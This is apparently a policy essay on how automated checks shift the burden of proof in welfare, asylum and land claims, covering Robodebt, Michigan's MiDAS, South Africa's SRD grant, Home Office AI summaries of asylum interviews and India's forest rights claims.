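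Many people couldn't produce the payslips and bank statements, because the letters asked about periods up to five years earlier and nobody had warned them to keep the records. The royal commission criticised the "sheer unreasonableness" of this burden, in a passage reproduced by Self-Employed Australia. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that the department had the power to request or compel the same documents itself. The department instead left the search to people who were much less likely to find them.

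By the end of May 2017, a tribunal had rejected income averaging as proof of a debt about 29 times. The government kept averaging for another two and a half years, without changing the scheme or appealing to a court that could have settled the question. The court eventually made a fairly narrow declaration that a debt was invalid where the government had relied solely on averaged tax data, without evidence that the person was likely to have earned a steady income. An employment contract with a fixed salary might therefore have been enough to justify averaging, but a person's failure to respond was not enough.

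### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency treated a failure to reply as evidence of fraud. Its automated system, MiDAS, compared claimants' reports with employers' reports, and in some cases spread a worker's earnings for a quarter evenly across its weeks. Someone who worked in January and claimed benefits in March could appear to have hidden wages. The agency sent her a questionnaire, often through an online account she no longer used, and gave her ten days to answer. If she didn't, the system found that she had committed fraud. She had to repay the benefits, with interest and a penalty of up to four times the amount, and the state could take the money from her wages and tax refunds.

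This default required the agency to infer both that the claimant's report was wrong and that she had lied. An unanswered questionnaire is some evidence that a person has no good explanation, but it is almost no evidence of what she intended months or years before.

The 93% error rate mentioned earlier came from the state's first review, which covered about 22,000 automatic findings. A fuller review in 2017 found that 85% of about 40,000 findings made by the computer alone were wrong, as were 44% of about 22,600 findings that involved staff. Staff may have caught some of the errors, or they may have handled stronger cases. Even a 44% error rate is too high for a procedure an agency uses to accuse people of fraud.

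### South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant

Both of those systems mostly checked payments already made, whereas in South Africa a failed check stops the next payment. The Social Relief of Distress grant, which began in May 2020, pays R370 a month (about US$23) to working-age adults with incomes of up to R624 a month.

The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) checks applicants against government databases, including those for tax, unemployment insurance and student aid. These databases are often out of date. Brenton van Vrede, a SASSA manager, told the investigative group Open Secrets that tax information could be 18 months old, and admitted that "a lot of people got excluded that should not have been excluded", as May (2026) reports in *Digital Profiteers (Part One)*. To get better information, SASSA turned to the banks. Each month, a bank totals the money that came into a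 person's account in the previous month and reports whether it exceeded R624.

Deposits aren't the same as income, so the bank check can be wrong about a claimant even though its sum may well be right. Van Vrede thought there was little chance of error because the program only had to do a sum. Buhle Sibya, an unemployed mother, lost her grant in January 2023 after the check found that she had additional income. She testified that the only money she had received was R1,000 towards her mother's burial. The legal scholar Mark Gaffley notes in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) that a deposit may also be a loan or money that the account holder is keeping for someone else.

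Because the check happens every month, even a small error rate affects many people over time. If it wrongly fails 3% of entitled recipients each month, and these errors are independent, about 31% of them will lose at least one payment in a year.

Two campaign groups, the Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants, challenged the rules, and in January 2025 Judge Leonard Twala found for them on most points. The High Court of South Africa's *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025) accepts that a large public programme needs safeguards against fraud and waste. But Twala found that both the database and bank checks excluded eligible people, and declared the regulations authorising them unconstitutional. He thought it absurd to make applicants responsible for updating the government's own databases. He also ruled that:

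- "income" means money a person receives regularly from work, business or investments, and "financial support" means regular money that she has a legal right to receive;
- people must be able to apply at SASSA's offices as well as online;
- people who appeal must be able to submit new evidence.

The old appeal rule barred applicants from adding information they hadn't given when they applied. Someone in Sibya's position could have challenged the bank's total but couldn't have sent in a receipt from the undertaker.

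Twala also concluded that the government kept using the checks to reduce spending. The government had estimated that 18.3 million people were poor enough to qualify, but had budgeted for only 10.5 million. That gap is good evidence that the programme depended on many eligible people not receiving the grant, but weaker evidence of why officials chose these particular checks, which Treasury defended as the most reliable way to verify individual income.

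Nobody knows how many people the checks wrongly exclude. The campaigners cited a 2021 estimate that 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people, or 35%, were being falsely rejected. Researchers made this estimate before the present rules existed, inferring it from the age of the unemployment data and how often people change jobs. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the campaigners cited a database error rate of 33% at the appeal and said that SASSA's system rejected 99% of applicants' appeals. A rejection rate that high could mean that nearly all the original refusals were right, but one would also expect it when people can't submit new evidence.

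Stricter rules introduced in April 2022 lowered the income limit and allowed only electronic applications. In a month, applications fell from 15.8 million to 8.1 million and approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million, so the share approved stayed at about 69%. Most of the people no longer in the programme had not applied under the new rules, so a better bank check would not have helped them.

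The government appealed, which suspended Twala's orders. At the hearing on 25 August 2026, its lawyer, Herman van Eeden, acknowledged that outdated databases could wrongly exclude people but said those people could appeal. He said the system had about 15 million people on it and that making staff process them would lead to "administrative paralysis". The judges asked why people who couldn't afford a phone had to apply online. Damons (2026) reports these exchanges in *South Africa*.

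The Supreme Court of Appeal reserved judgment and had not ruled by 25 November, according to Damons (2026), in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*. The government has extended the grant to March 2028 and is waiting for the ruling before finalising a permanent replacement. SASSA's contracts with six banks also cover checks every six months on other grants, including those for children, disabled people and pensioners.

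Van Eeden makes a strong argument against having staff decide every claim. But SASSA could use its existing application system to ask people about a suspicious deposit, and send only disputed answers to staff.

### Whether payment continues during the check

Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), changed who must prove what in its child benefit checks in 2025. It was using Home Office travel records to find families who had moved abroad but still received the benefit. If the records showed that a parent had left and not returned, HMRC stopped the payment and asked for proof that the family still lived in Britain. It did this to about 23,500 claimants.

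The travel records missed some return journeys. A family who flew from Belfast and came home through Dublin would seem never to have returned, because nobody records arrivals by road across the Irish border. HMRC had also stopped comparing the travel records with payroll records, which could have shown that a parent was still working in Britain. After complaints, it restored the comparison and began giving people a month to reply before stopping their payments.

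After this change, a family with a working postal address and an hour to spare could correct an error in the travel records without missing a payment. The records were no more accurate than before, and a parent who was in hospital that month could still lose the benefit.

The agency has a reasonable case for eventually stopping child benefit when nobody replies. A family that has emigrated may never see the letter, so silence is better evidence of ineligibility here than in a check on old wages. But the agency should first look for signs that the family is still in the country, such as a child's school attendance or a parent's recent wages.

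The Department for Work and Pensions, which runs Britain's main working-age benefit, Universal Credit, tested machine learning on live cases in 2026 as a way to choose which claims to review. A model used only for this purpose can't refuse a claim. But a claimant under review has to supply whatever information the department requests, and if she doesn't, the department can suspend her payments and later end her claim. If the model tends to select people who struggle to reply, such as those with severe depression, more of them will lose their benefit even if it never assesses their eligibility. The department should therefore count claims that ended because the claimant didn't reply separately from those in which it found the claimant ineligible. If it counts both as successful detections, the model may appear to be good at finding fraud when it is actually selecting people who don't reply.

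### Better defaults

An agency can require a second piece of evidence before it stops a payment. Suppose 9,000 of its 10,000 recipients are entitled to their payments. An outdated database flags 20% of the entitled recipients and 80% of the others. A separate bank check flags 10% of the entitled recipients and 80% of the others.

| The agency stops payment when | Entitled people it stops | Ineligible people it stops |
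|---|---|---|
| The database flags the person | 1,800 | 800 |
| The database and the bank check both flag her | 180 | 640 |

Under the database check alone, 69% of the people who lose their benefit are entitled to it. Requiring both flags spares 1,620 of them and misses 160 ineligible people. This works so well because the example assumes the two checks err independently. If an employer forgets to report that someone has left, the tax and unemployment databases may both show her as employed, and the second database then adds very little.

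Even when both checks flag someone, 22% of the people flagged are entitled to the benefit, which is a reason to keep paying while the agency asks them for an explanation. Suppose this takes a month and the benefit is $500. If the agency has only the database flag, continuing to pay costs $400,000 for the 800 ineligible people and protects 1,800 entitled ones. That is worthwhile if a month without the benefit would do each entitled person more than $222 worth of harm. After both checks, continuing to pay costs $320,000 and protects only 180 entitled people, so the harm to each would have to exceed about $1,780. The case for continued payment is therefore strongest when the evidence is poor, yet HMRC at first stopped payments on the basis of a single incomplete source.

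Agencies sometimes propose to treat missing data as neutral, counting a blank field or an unanswered letter neither for nor against the claimant. This is often close to right for a blank field, which may only mean that an employer filed late. It is a little too generous for an unanswered letter if ineligible people are less likely to reply. In the example with 1,000 letters, 60% of the recipients were entitled, but only 43% of those who didn't reply were. Neutral treatment would leave the estimate at 60%, which is much closer to the true figure than the zero that Robodebt's default in effect assumed.

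Deciding who should have to find the evidence is harder. A sensible rule is to ask whichever side can get it more easily. An agency with legal powers can obtain five-year-old payslips from an employer more easily than a former shop assistant can. But SASSA had no easy way to learn why someone had given Sibya R1,000, and she could have explained it in a sentence. For facts of that kind, the agency should ask the claimant and accept a plausible answer unless it has evidence against it, because the claimant may not have a receipt, particularly if relatives paid in cash.

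Presuming that people are entitled makes more sense for existing recipients than for new applicants. The agency has already found an existing recipient eligible, and she has probably arranged her rent and food around the payment. If the agency believes her circumstances have changed, it should have to prove it. The agency has made no such finding about a new applicant and may not even know she exists, so it is fair to ask her to prove her identity first.

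The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that Australia's benefits agency design its processes primarily around the people who use them. For automated checks, this would mean finding out how many people can reply to a letter before making their income depend on a reply.

### The case for stricter defaults

The best argument for a strict default is that if an agency keeps paying people who ignore its letters, anyone with something to hide will ignore them. A dishonest claimant who sends nothing would then keep her full benefit, while an honest one who sends in her payslips might lose part of hers because of a small mistake.

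Lenient checks can also be very expensive. Early in the pandemic, the US government let many unemployment claimants certify their own eligibility without supporting documents. Criminals used stolen identities to claim on a large scale, which added to the fraud losses described earlier. Strict identity checks before the first payment would have prevented some of this fraud, and the money was very hard to recover once it had been paid.

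Checks on existing recipients find real overpayments too. The Robodebt class action covered about 648,000 people, and about 202,000 of them got nothing from the 2021 settlement. The government had worked out their debts largely from payslips, bank statements and other information they had supplied, and the judge thought their claims would probably fail. Asking people about mismatched records was therefore reasonable, and it led to many debts with a proper basis.

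South Africa's Treasury adds that money for the grant has to come from a small number of taxpayers or from other programmes. Its lawyer, Gilbert Marcus, told the appeal court that no system handling millions of applications could be perfect. He put the cost of what the campaigners wanted at R93 billion to R139 billion a year, compared with a recent budget of about R250 billion for all social grants. The campaigners' lawyer replied that Treasury had presented the highest possible costs, and that the campaigners were asking for gradual increases.

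These are serious arguments, but they don't justify treating silence as proof. An agency can get payslips directly from the employer, and if they show an overpayment, the recipient gains nothing by ignoring the agency's letters. This won't work for someone paid in cash, but Robodebt's averaging wouldn't have detected that income either, because it relied on wages that employers had reported to the tax office.

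The government told the High Court that a narrower definition of income would cost up to R60 billion more a year. Most of that would presumably go to people like Sibya, whom the court considered eligible, so much of Treasury's estimate isn't a loss to fraud. If the country can't afford to pay them, the government could propose a lower income limit and defend it in public, although the courts might strike that down too. A lower limit would at least direct the money to the poorest applicants, whereas a check that counts burial money as income excludes people more or less by accident, including some of the poorest.

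A strict default may not save money either. Australia's government expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). Instead it had to refund the A$751 million it had recovered, and it agreed to settlements of A$112 million and up to A$548.5 million. The New Daily (2026) puts the total cost at more than A$2.4 billion. That is roughly the sum of the settlements and the full A$1.763 billion in withdrawn debts, but the government had never collected about A$1 billion of those debts. The settlements alone cost up to A$660.5 million, before the expense of running the scheme and undoing it. The later settlement also covers people who became mentally ill after someone close to them died, where a Robodebt had contributed to the death.

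The incentive argument does show that an agency can't keep paying forever while it waits for a reply. Before it stops an existing benefit, it should get whatever records it can, look for a second source and try to reach the person by phone or through someone who already helps her. If all this fails, it can suspend the payment without closing the claim, and pay the arrears as soon as she gets in touch and shows that she was entitled. This would still leave some people without money for a while, but they wouldn't have to apply again or prove that they hadn't committed fraud. If the agency suspects fraud, it should have to find evidence of intent, however long the person has been silent.

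## Applying a low standard of proof to asylum claims summarised by AI

Evidence for an asylum claim is often harder to get than a lost payslip, which an employer can usually replace. Many people flee without papers, and a secret police force won't confirm that it is looking for someone, so a claim may rest almost entirely on what the claimant says at interview. Refugee law allows for this by protecting people even when the harm they fear is less likely than not. To apply such a low standard, a decision-maker has to take minor and doubtful evidence seriously, and a summary can easily leave such evidence out.

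### Why a one-in-ten risk can be enough

The 1951 Refugee Convention protects people who are outside their own country and have a "well-founded fear" of persecution because of their race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership of a particular social group. It doesn't specify how likely the persecution must be. In *INS v. Cardoza-Fonseca* (1987), the US Supreme Court held that asylum applicants don't have to show that persecution is more likely than not. An immigration judge had required this of Luz Marina Cardoza-Fonseca, who feared that if she returned to Nicaragua, the government would interrogate her about her brother, whom it had imprisoned and tortured. The Court borrowed an example from a legal scholar, who imagined a country where one adult man in ten is killed or sent to a labour camp by the authorities. Any man who escaped would have good reason to fear going back.

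American law still applies the "more likely than not" standard to *withholding of removal*, a narrower protection than asylum. Officials must grant withholding to anyone who qualifies, whereas asylum is at their discretion.

British courts ask whether there is a "reasonable degree of likelihood" of persecution, a test the House of Lords adopted in *Sivakumaran* (1988). A one-in-ten chance is enough, according to the Upper Tribunal's *UI-2025-004745* (2026), an appeal decision that guides judges in asylum cases. The House of Lords justified the low standard by "the relative gravity of the consequences" of being wrong. A threshold of 0.10 corresponds to treating a wrongful denial as nine times as bad as a wrongful approval. The judges didn't calculate a ratio, and anyone who compares a killing with an unnecessary residence permit may well want a higher one.

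The one-in-ten figure is a risk of persecution, whereas the thresholds discussed earlier were for the chance that a claim is valid. A woman who faces a 10% risk of persecution is a refugee even if she would not have been harmed, so protecting her is not a wrongful approval. The approval would be wrongful if she had invented the story behind the 10% estimate and was in no danger.

To estimate the danger an asylum claimant faces, officials must weigh together the evidence they are sure of, the evidence they think is probably true, and the evidence they doubt but cannot dismiss. They may discard only what they are confident did not happen. The Court of Appeal set out this approach in *Karanakaran* (2000). It rejected, for asylum claims, the method of civil courts, which treat whatever probably happened as certain and disregard the rest.

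Suppose a man describes three separate threats, and the official thinks each is 40% likely to have happened. If any of them did, he faces a 30% risk of persecution, and otherwise he faces none. The civil method disregards all three threats, so he appears safe. But if the threats are independent, there is a 78% chance that at least one happened, which makes his overall risk about 24%. The threats might instead be all true or all false, since a liar could have invented all three, but his risk would still be 12%. Judges don't do this arithmetic, and Lord Justice Sedley wrote in *Karanakaran* that "no probabilistic cut-off operates here". But the example illustrates why they refuse to discard doubtful evidence.

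Canadian law is less consistent. In *Refugee Law's Fact-Finding Crisis* (2018), the legal scholar Hilary Evans Cameron found that it contains two opposed error preferences. One line of rulings resolves doubt in the claimant's favour, because returning a refugee to danger is the worse mistake, while another resolves doubt against the claimant, as if accepting an unfounded claim were worse. A decision-maker can presume that sworn testimony is true or demand better proof, and cite case law for either approach. Two people with the same story can therefore get different decisions even when both decision-makers follow the law. Evans Cameron argues that the law should always resolve doubt in the claimant's favour.

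### How Britain raised the standard for part of the test

Parliament changed the British test for asylum claims made on or after 28 June 2022. Under section 32 of the Nationality and Borders Act 2022, a decision-maker answers up to five questions in order.

| Question | Standard of proof |
|---|---|
| Does the claimant have a characteristic, such as a religion or political opinion, that could make her fear persecution, or do her persecutors think she has? | More likely than not |
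| Does she in fact fear persecution because of it? | More likely than not |
| Would she face persecution because of it if she returned? | Reasonable likelihood |
| Would she lack protection from it? | Reasonable likelihood |
| Could she live safely in another part of the country? | Reasonable likelihood |

If the answer to either of the first two is no, the asylum claim fails and the official need not go on.

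In its notes to the act, the government described the existing standard as low and said it wanted a clear two-part test, with a higher standard of proof for part of it. Ministers also argued that people can reasonably be expected to show who they are and what they fear. This argument has some force, because the first two questions are about the claimant herself, while nobody can prove what a foreign police force will do in the future. A higher standard should also stop some invented claims. But a man who spent years hiding his religion or sexuality may have no more proof of that than of the rest of his claim.

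Suppose an official thinks it 45% likely that a man has secretly converted to another religion, and that a real convert would face an 80% risk of persecution. His overall risk is 36%, which would have been more than enough under the old approach. His claim now fails at the first question, because 45% is less than 50%. Section 32 doesn't cover claims under the European Convention on Human Rights, which forbids sending anyone to a real risk of torture. The official must therefore reconsider his whole account under the lower standard, and may still have to let him stay.

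Even judges have found this hard to apply. The Upper Tribunal case concerned an Afghan man who said the Taliban had tried to recruit him. In April 2025 a judge tested his account on the balance of probabilities, then treated his failure to meet that standard as deciding his human-rights claim too. The Home Office conceded that both steps were wrong, and the tribunal ordered a new hearing. It also ruled that section 32 doesn't require claimants to prove each event in their account. The higher standard applies only to the answers to the first two questions, and officials must still weigh doubtful evidence in answering them.

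Amnesty UK's *Letter to Minister for Border Security and Asylum concerning asylum decision-making* (2025) links a sharp fall in the share of successful claims to the 2022 act, and asks the government to repeal the relevant provisions. The timing suggests a connection, but changes in who applies and in how staff work could also have lowered that share. The grant rate alone doesn't show how many of the extra refusals were wrong.

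### The two Home Office tools

The official who decides a British asylum claim isn't always the one who interviewed the claimant, and may know her only from the interview transcript. The Home Office has a tool called Asylum Case Summarisation that summarises these transcripts. A second tool, Asylum Policy Search, lets staff type a question about a country and get an answer based on the department's country notes. All asylum decision-makers have had the search tool since July 2025 and the summariser since April 2026. According to the Open Rights Group investigation, both run on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024.

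The search tool draws on notes that summarise other reports. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) points out that the department is slow to update the notes, so an answer that matches them may still describe a country as it was before a coup. Unusual claims are also more likely to depend on facts that no general note covers.

Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) lists several risks for the summariser, drawn from research on language models. Models can neglect the middle of a long text, misjudge which facts matter and miss what a speaker only implies. In one study it cites, *Reading Subtext* (2024), writers checked summaries of their own unpublished short stories and found factual mistakes in more than half of the summaries from each of three models. The best models have improved a great deal since then, but the Home Office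 isn't using the best current ones. Short stories differ from asylum interviews, but people describing torture or rape through an interpreter also often leave things unsaid.

In *Artificial Intelligence for a Reduction of False Denials in Refugee Claims*, Evans Cameron and the economists Avi Goldfarb and Leah Morris argue that officials underestimate how uncertain their own judgements are. Machine learning could make that uncertainty visible, which would prevent wrongful denials if the law resolved doubt in the claimant's favour. A summariser may instead hide that uncertainty by turning a hesitant, confused answer into a fluent sentence.

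Fabricated evidence is a separate problem. *Une Marocaine demande l'asile, Londres lui oppose un rapport fantôme* (Betty de G., 2026) reports that in July 2026 a judge found the Home Office had refused asylum to a Moroccan woman and her child based on an official note that probably never existed. The note supposedly showed that they could safely return to Morocco. The judge suspected an AI hallucination, but nobody has publicly connected the note to either of the department's tools.

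Tuckett (2026), in *An inspection of asylum casework*, a report by the independent chief inspector of borders and immigration, found that some staff had used ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot in decision letters and interviews, which the department doesn't allow. Managers told the inspectors that they had dealt with these incidents. Banning the official tools might push more staff towards unofficial ones, whose output nobody samples.

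### How one missing sentence can decide a claim

Suppose a woman says she took part in a banned protest two years ago. On page 38 of the transcript, she adds that two men went to her mother's house last month and asked for the daughter's new address. The summary describes the protest but leaves out the visit.

The official accepts that she is a political opponent and is afraid, so the claim depends on the danger she would face. He estimates from country reports that the risk of persecution is 6% for a protester nobody is looking for and 40% for one the police are still looking for. His overall estimate of her risk depends on whether he knows about the visit and how strongly he believes it happened.

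| What the official knows about the visit | Estimated risk |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because the summary omits it | 6% |
| He thinks it 15% likely to have happened | 11% |
| He thinks it 50% likely | 23% |
| He thinks it 90% likely | 37% |

If a one-in-ten risk is enough, she loses in the first row and wins in all the others. She should win even if he thinks she probably made the visit up. If the law required a risk above 50%, she would lose in every row, and the missing sentence would make no difference. An omission is therefore more dangerous under a low standard, because a single doubtful fact can be enough to win.

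Omissions can also cause wrongful approvals. If the official thinks the visit 15% likely, and the summary leaves out that the claimant went home for a wedding last year and had no trouble at the airport, he may grant a claim he would have refused after reading the full transcript. He can't detect either kind of error from the summary, because nothing in it shows that a fact is missing.

### What the 2024 pilots measured

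The Home Office tested the summariser in two of its decision-making units, chosen because they were available. In May and June 2024, 60 decision-makers used it and 15 worked without it. In September and October, 45 used it and 15 did not. The decision-makers logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it. The tool saved 23 minutes per transcript, or 32%, which implies an average of about 49 minutes with the tool and 72 without it. In the search tool's pilot, which ran in two other units, 50 users logged 270 cases and a comparison group of 30 logged 214.

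The Home Office also checked a sample of decisions from each group with Calibre, its system for scoring casework. A similar share passed in each group, so it concluded that neither tool had made decisions better or worse. This is weak evidence that the summariser is safe, because the groups were small. Suppose 10% of decisions are wrong without the tool and 15% with it. Even if reviewers had checked all 429 cases and recognised every mistake, chance could have shifted the difference between the groups by about seven percentage points either way, so the pilot would probably not have detected the five-point increase.

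Calibre classes errors as minor, significant or critical, but a reviewer who doesn't reread the transcript may not notice a missing fact. Tuckett reports that when senior staff checked a sample of reviewers' quality assessments of decisions in the year to October 2025, they found only 38% satisfactory. His inspectors calculated that 54% of decisions in the main units met the department's quality standard that year, while the department's own figure was 62%, and nobody could reconcile the two.

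The most serious limitation is that, as a precaution, specialists withdrew the flawed 9% of summaries before decision-makers saw them, and staff decided those cases in the usual way. This protected the claimants, but it also meant the pilot could not test how flawed summaries affect decisions. Suppose 90 of 1,000 summaries are flawed, and one flawed summary in five leads to a wrongful denial. Live use would then cause 18 wrongful denials, but the pilot would cause none, and the Home Office would correctly report that the tool had not affected the decisions it examined.

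The pilot therefore measured only what happens when an expert has already approved the summary. It probably also overstates the time saved under that arrangement, because the decision-makers logged their own time and not the specialists'. To find out how flawed summaries affect decisions, the department could have had staff draft decisions from unfiltered summaries, while a second official read the full transcript and made the actual decision in each case. Comparing the drafts with the actual decisions would have shown the harm flawed summaries can do without exposing claimants to it.

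Users' opinions are inconclusive too. The published survey results for the summariser come from 26 people. Most said it helped them understand a case quickly, but only 42% thought it gave the right amount of information, and six (23%) were not fully confident in it. None of the 11 staff interviewed afterwards believed that the summaries had influenced their decisions, but few people would notice if missing a fact had changed their decision.

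### What has happened since the rollout

The specialists no longer read every summary. Between April and July 2026 they checked 203, of which 139 passed and 45 failed, according to Illingworth (2026) in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*. The other 19 have no reported result. A second review covered 56 summaries that had failed or been flagged, and 30 of those failed it. EIN's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that Open Rights Group calculated failure rates of 22% and 15% from the two stages and called both significantly higher than the pilot's 9%.

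The two rates are hard to compare. If the 203 were a random sample, the first rate could be from about 16% to 28%, and the second from about 10% to 20%. The test also seems to have changed. Open Rights Group found the meaning of "fail" unclear, but Illingworth quotes a definition the Home Office gave in September. A summary fails if specialists judge it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or give it 2 or less for consistency, which measures factual correctness. They also score its relevance, including whether it left out the most important facts, but a low relevance score doesn't make it fail.

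In the pilot, missing information was a reason to remove a summary. Under the new test, a summary that omits the visit to the mother's house could pass if the rest is accurate and a specialist still finds it useful. So the 22% can't be compared directly with the 9%, and it may understate the kind of error that matters most under a low standard of proof.

Open Rights Group also found that specialists had checked only 0.3% of summaries. This figure is based on an estimate that the department handled about 70,000 cases in those four months, not on a count of summaries, so the true share could be higher. A random sample of 203 would be large enough to roughly estimate the overall failure rate, but far too small to show whether the tool does worse with, say, Eritrean claimants or survivors of sexual violence. Checking so few summaries also protects almost no claimants. If 22% of 10,000 summaries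 are flawed, specialists who read 0.3% of the 10,000 will catch about seven flawed ones, and the other 2,193 or so will go to decision-makers.

Decision-makers can report a bad summary to an inbox, which received seven reports in four months. They either seldom notice the flaws or seldom report them. The search tool is now checked even less. Alex Norris, then the responsible minister, told Parliament in April that specialists were still testing it, but his successor, Anna Turley, confirmed in August that the testing had stopped.

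The Home Office mainly replies that people make the decisions. According to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026), a spokesperson told WIRED that the tools only help trained caseworkers find their way around interview records and policy, and "cannot be used in isolation". The department also says it monitors the tools regularly and will publish new evaluations. It has rejected an independent audit for now because the tools are still at an early stage, but that reason is weaker because staff already use them on real claims.

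Routine quality checks ask whether staff considered every document, as the rules require. But *AI in Asylum Decisions*, a briefing for Parliament (Alsherif and Deen, 2026), notes that there is no requirement to compare a summary with its source. The barristers in the Open Rights Group opinion doubt that the tool could save much time if everyone read the whole transcript carefully. It might save some, since knowing the outline of a story can help a reader follow the details faster. But the pilot measured the saving in time spent reviewing transcripts, so at least part of it may come from less careful reading. The experiments on automation bias described earlier give little reason to assume that people will catch the summary's errors.

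Pressure on staff makes this worse. In a July 2025 survey by the inspectors, 211 of 252 decision-makers said senior managers put quantity first, and five said quality. Decision-makers typically leave after about 11 months, so many are still learning. Of those who gave an opinion on the AI tools, about half agreed that the tools were accurate and relevant, and 15% disagreed. Very few had used the summariser by then, so these answers mostly concern the search tool, which Tuckett found varied in effectiveness and reliability.

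It isn't clear that the tools have made the system faster. The number of people waiting for a first decision halved in the year to June 2026. But Open Rights Group calculated that the department made about 42% fewer initial decisions per month after April 2026 than in the same period of 2025, and that the average time from interview to decision rose by 29%. Staff shortages or harder cases could explain both the drop in decisions and the longer wait after interview.

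A small increase in appeals would also cancel any saving. The legal opinion cites a press report that each asylum appeal costs around £4,000. If an hour of a caseworker's time costs £30, saving 23 minutes is worth £11.50, so one extra appeal for every 350 or so summaries would cancel the benefit.

The department may soon have to repeat its tests, because OpenAI told WIRED that it would retire GPT-4 in January 2027. WIRED reported that the tools use GPT-4, though Open Rights Group names GPT-4o. A newer model would probably make fewer mistakes, but it may make different ones, and neither the pilots nor the 203 checks would show how often. The borders inspector has asked Open Rights Group for more information while choosing what to inspect next year, but hasn't confirmed that the inspections will include the tools.

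### Comparing the safeguards

The summaries don't show where in the transcript each statement comes from. The designers left references out of the pilot to keep it technically simple, and the department said it could reconsider. Adding them would take little work and would let an official check a surprising statement in seconds. But references would cover only what the summary mentions, so they would not have led our official to page 38.

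| Safeguard | False statements | Omissions | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links to the transcript | Easy to check | Stay hidden | Some software work |
| An index instead of a summary | Less likely to arise | Fewer, if staff read around each entry | More reading |
| Showing the claimant the summary | She can correct them | She can point them out | Delay, translation and legal help |
| Refusals that rely only on the transcript | Harder to use against her | Caught if staff reread it | More time on each refusal |

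The Open Rights Group opinion suggests the second option, an index. It might list paragraphs 10, 34 and 56 as describing torture, and the official would then read the claimant's own words. The index could still omit a relevant paragraph. For the country notes, the barristers suggest clearer headings, better writing and an ordinary search function, none of which can introduce an invented fact.

The claimant is the person most likely to notice that the summary leaves out the visit to her mother, because she knows what she said and why it matters. At present she may see the transcript but not the summary. EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office’s use of AI in determining asylum claims* reports the barristers' argument that fairness entitles her to see the summary too, and to know that AI is involved. The department could send her the summary with the transcript and allow her a week or two to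 respond. Claimants without a lawyer or good English would need help, or the safeguard would mostly benefit people who already have the best advice. Some claimants might use the chance to improve their stories, but an official can check any correction against the recording of the interview.

Summaries are least suitable for judging whether someone is telling the truth. Officials often refuse a claim because the account is inconsistent or lacks detail, and the Home Office gave both reasons for rejecting the Afghan man's story. Summarising removes detail by design, and it can also create inconsistencies. If "around 2003, or maybe later" becomes "2003", for example, the account seems to contradict a document dated 2005. The department should therefore forbid staff to rely on a summary for any finding about credibility, and require each such finding in a refusal to cite the question and answer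 in the transcript that support it.

This rule is hard to enforce, since an official who has read a misleading summary can't forget it. He could read the transcript first and then use the summary to refresh his memory, which some pilot users said it was useful for. The software could withhold the summary until he had opened the transcript, and record which pages he viewed. He would save less than 23 minutes, but he would have the chance to see page 38 before forming an opinion.

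The department could also let officials rely on summaries when they approve claims, and require a full reading only before a refusal, to protect the people with the most to lose. That would fit the law's preference for protecting too many people over protecting too few. The barristers similarly suggest that AI might be better suited to clearly valid claims. But approvals need some checking too. In 2025 a Home Office team reviewed 47 of 348 decisions to grant asylum and judged that 37 didn't contain enough evidence to support a decision. A real refugee's file can lack evidence, so Tuckett goes too far in reporting that these decisions were therefore likely to be incorrect. Officials were still approving claims without recording why, though, and a summary that makes a weak story read smoothly could encourage more of this. A full reading of a random sample of approvals would show how often it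 happens.

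## Choosing what counts as evidence in land claims

Asylum officials rely on testimony because they can seldom get anything better. Officials who decide land claims may also have a satellite image of the plot, which can seem so much more objective than an old farmer's testimony that they stop weighing other evidence. India's forest rights rules forbid officials from disregarding other evidence in this way, but claimants have repeatedly accused them of doing so. A wrongful approval of a land claim may also take a field from a family with a better right to it, a problem that is rarer with benefits or asylum.

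### India's Forest Rights Act

India's colonial and later governments turned large areas into state forest without properly recording the rights of the people who lived there. The Forest Rights Act of 2006 lets these people claim the land they live on or farm. It covers forest-dwelling members of Scheduled Tribes, which are communities India lists for special protection. It also covers "other traditional forest dwellers", who must show that they or their community lived mainly in the forest for three generations, or 75 years.

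Either kind of claimant must have occupied the land before 13 December 2005 and still have held it when the act took effect at the end of 2007. The title covers only the land the claimant occupies, up to four hectares. Heirs can inherit it, but nobody can sell it. A village can also claim shared rights, for example to graze animals, collect bamboo or manage the forest.

Gujarat High Court's *Action Research in Community Health & Development Versus State of Gujarat* (2013) describes how a claim proceeds.

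1. The village assembly, or *gram sabha*, receives the claim. Its forest rights committee visits the plot and hears any objections from the forest department.
2. The assembly votes on a recommendation and sends it to a sub-divisional committee of officials and local representatives.
3. A district committee makes the final decision. Until then, nobody may evict the claimant.

Under Rule 13, the committees must consider more than one kind of evidence. Evidence can include land registers, maps, satellite images, voter cards, court papers, houses, wells, burial grounds, embankments around fields and written statements by elders other than the claimant. Since 2012, Rule 12A has barred the committees from insisting on any particular document or refusing a claim on merely technical grounds. Satellite images may supplement other evidence but not replace it.

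Rule 12A also has a default that works against the government. If forest officials miss the site visit and object later, the village inspects the plot again. If they miss that visit too, the assembly's findings from the visit are final.

### What a satellite image can miss

In 2010 Gujarat began using satellite images to check claims for which the forest department had no records. A state institute, BISAG, laid village maps over images from 2005 and 2007, marked the areas that looked cultivated and sent printed maps to the committees. The claimants who later sued said that in almost every village these maps left out 40 to 50% of the cultivated land they had claimed.

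An image's value as evidence depends heavily on when it was taken. An image from March 2005 can't show a field that a family cleared that October, in time to qualify, and one from March 2006 may show a field cleared too late to qualify. The season also matters, because a farmer who grows one rain-fed crop a year has bare ground in the dry months, and cloud may hide the crop when it is green.

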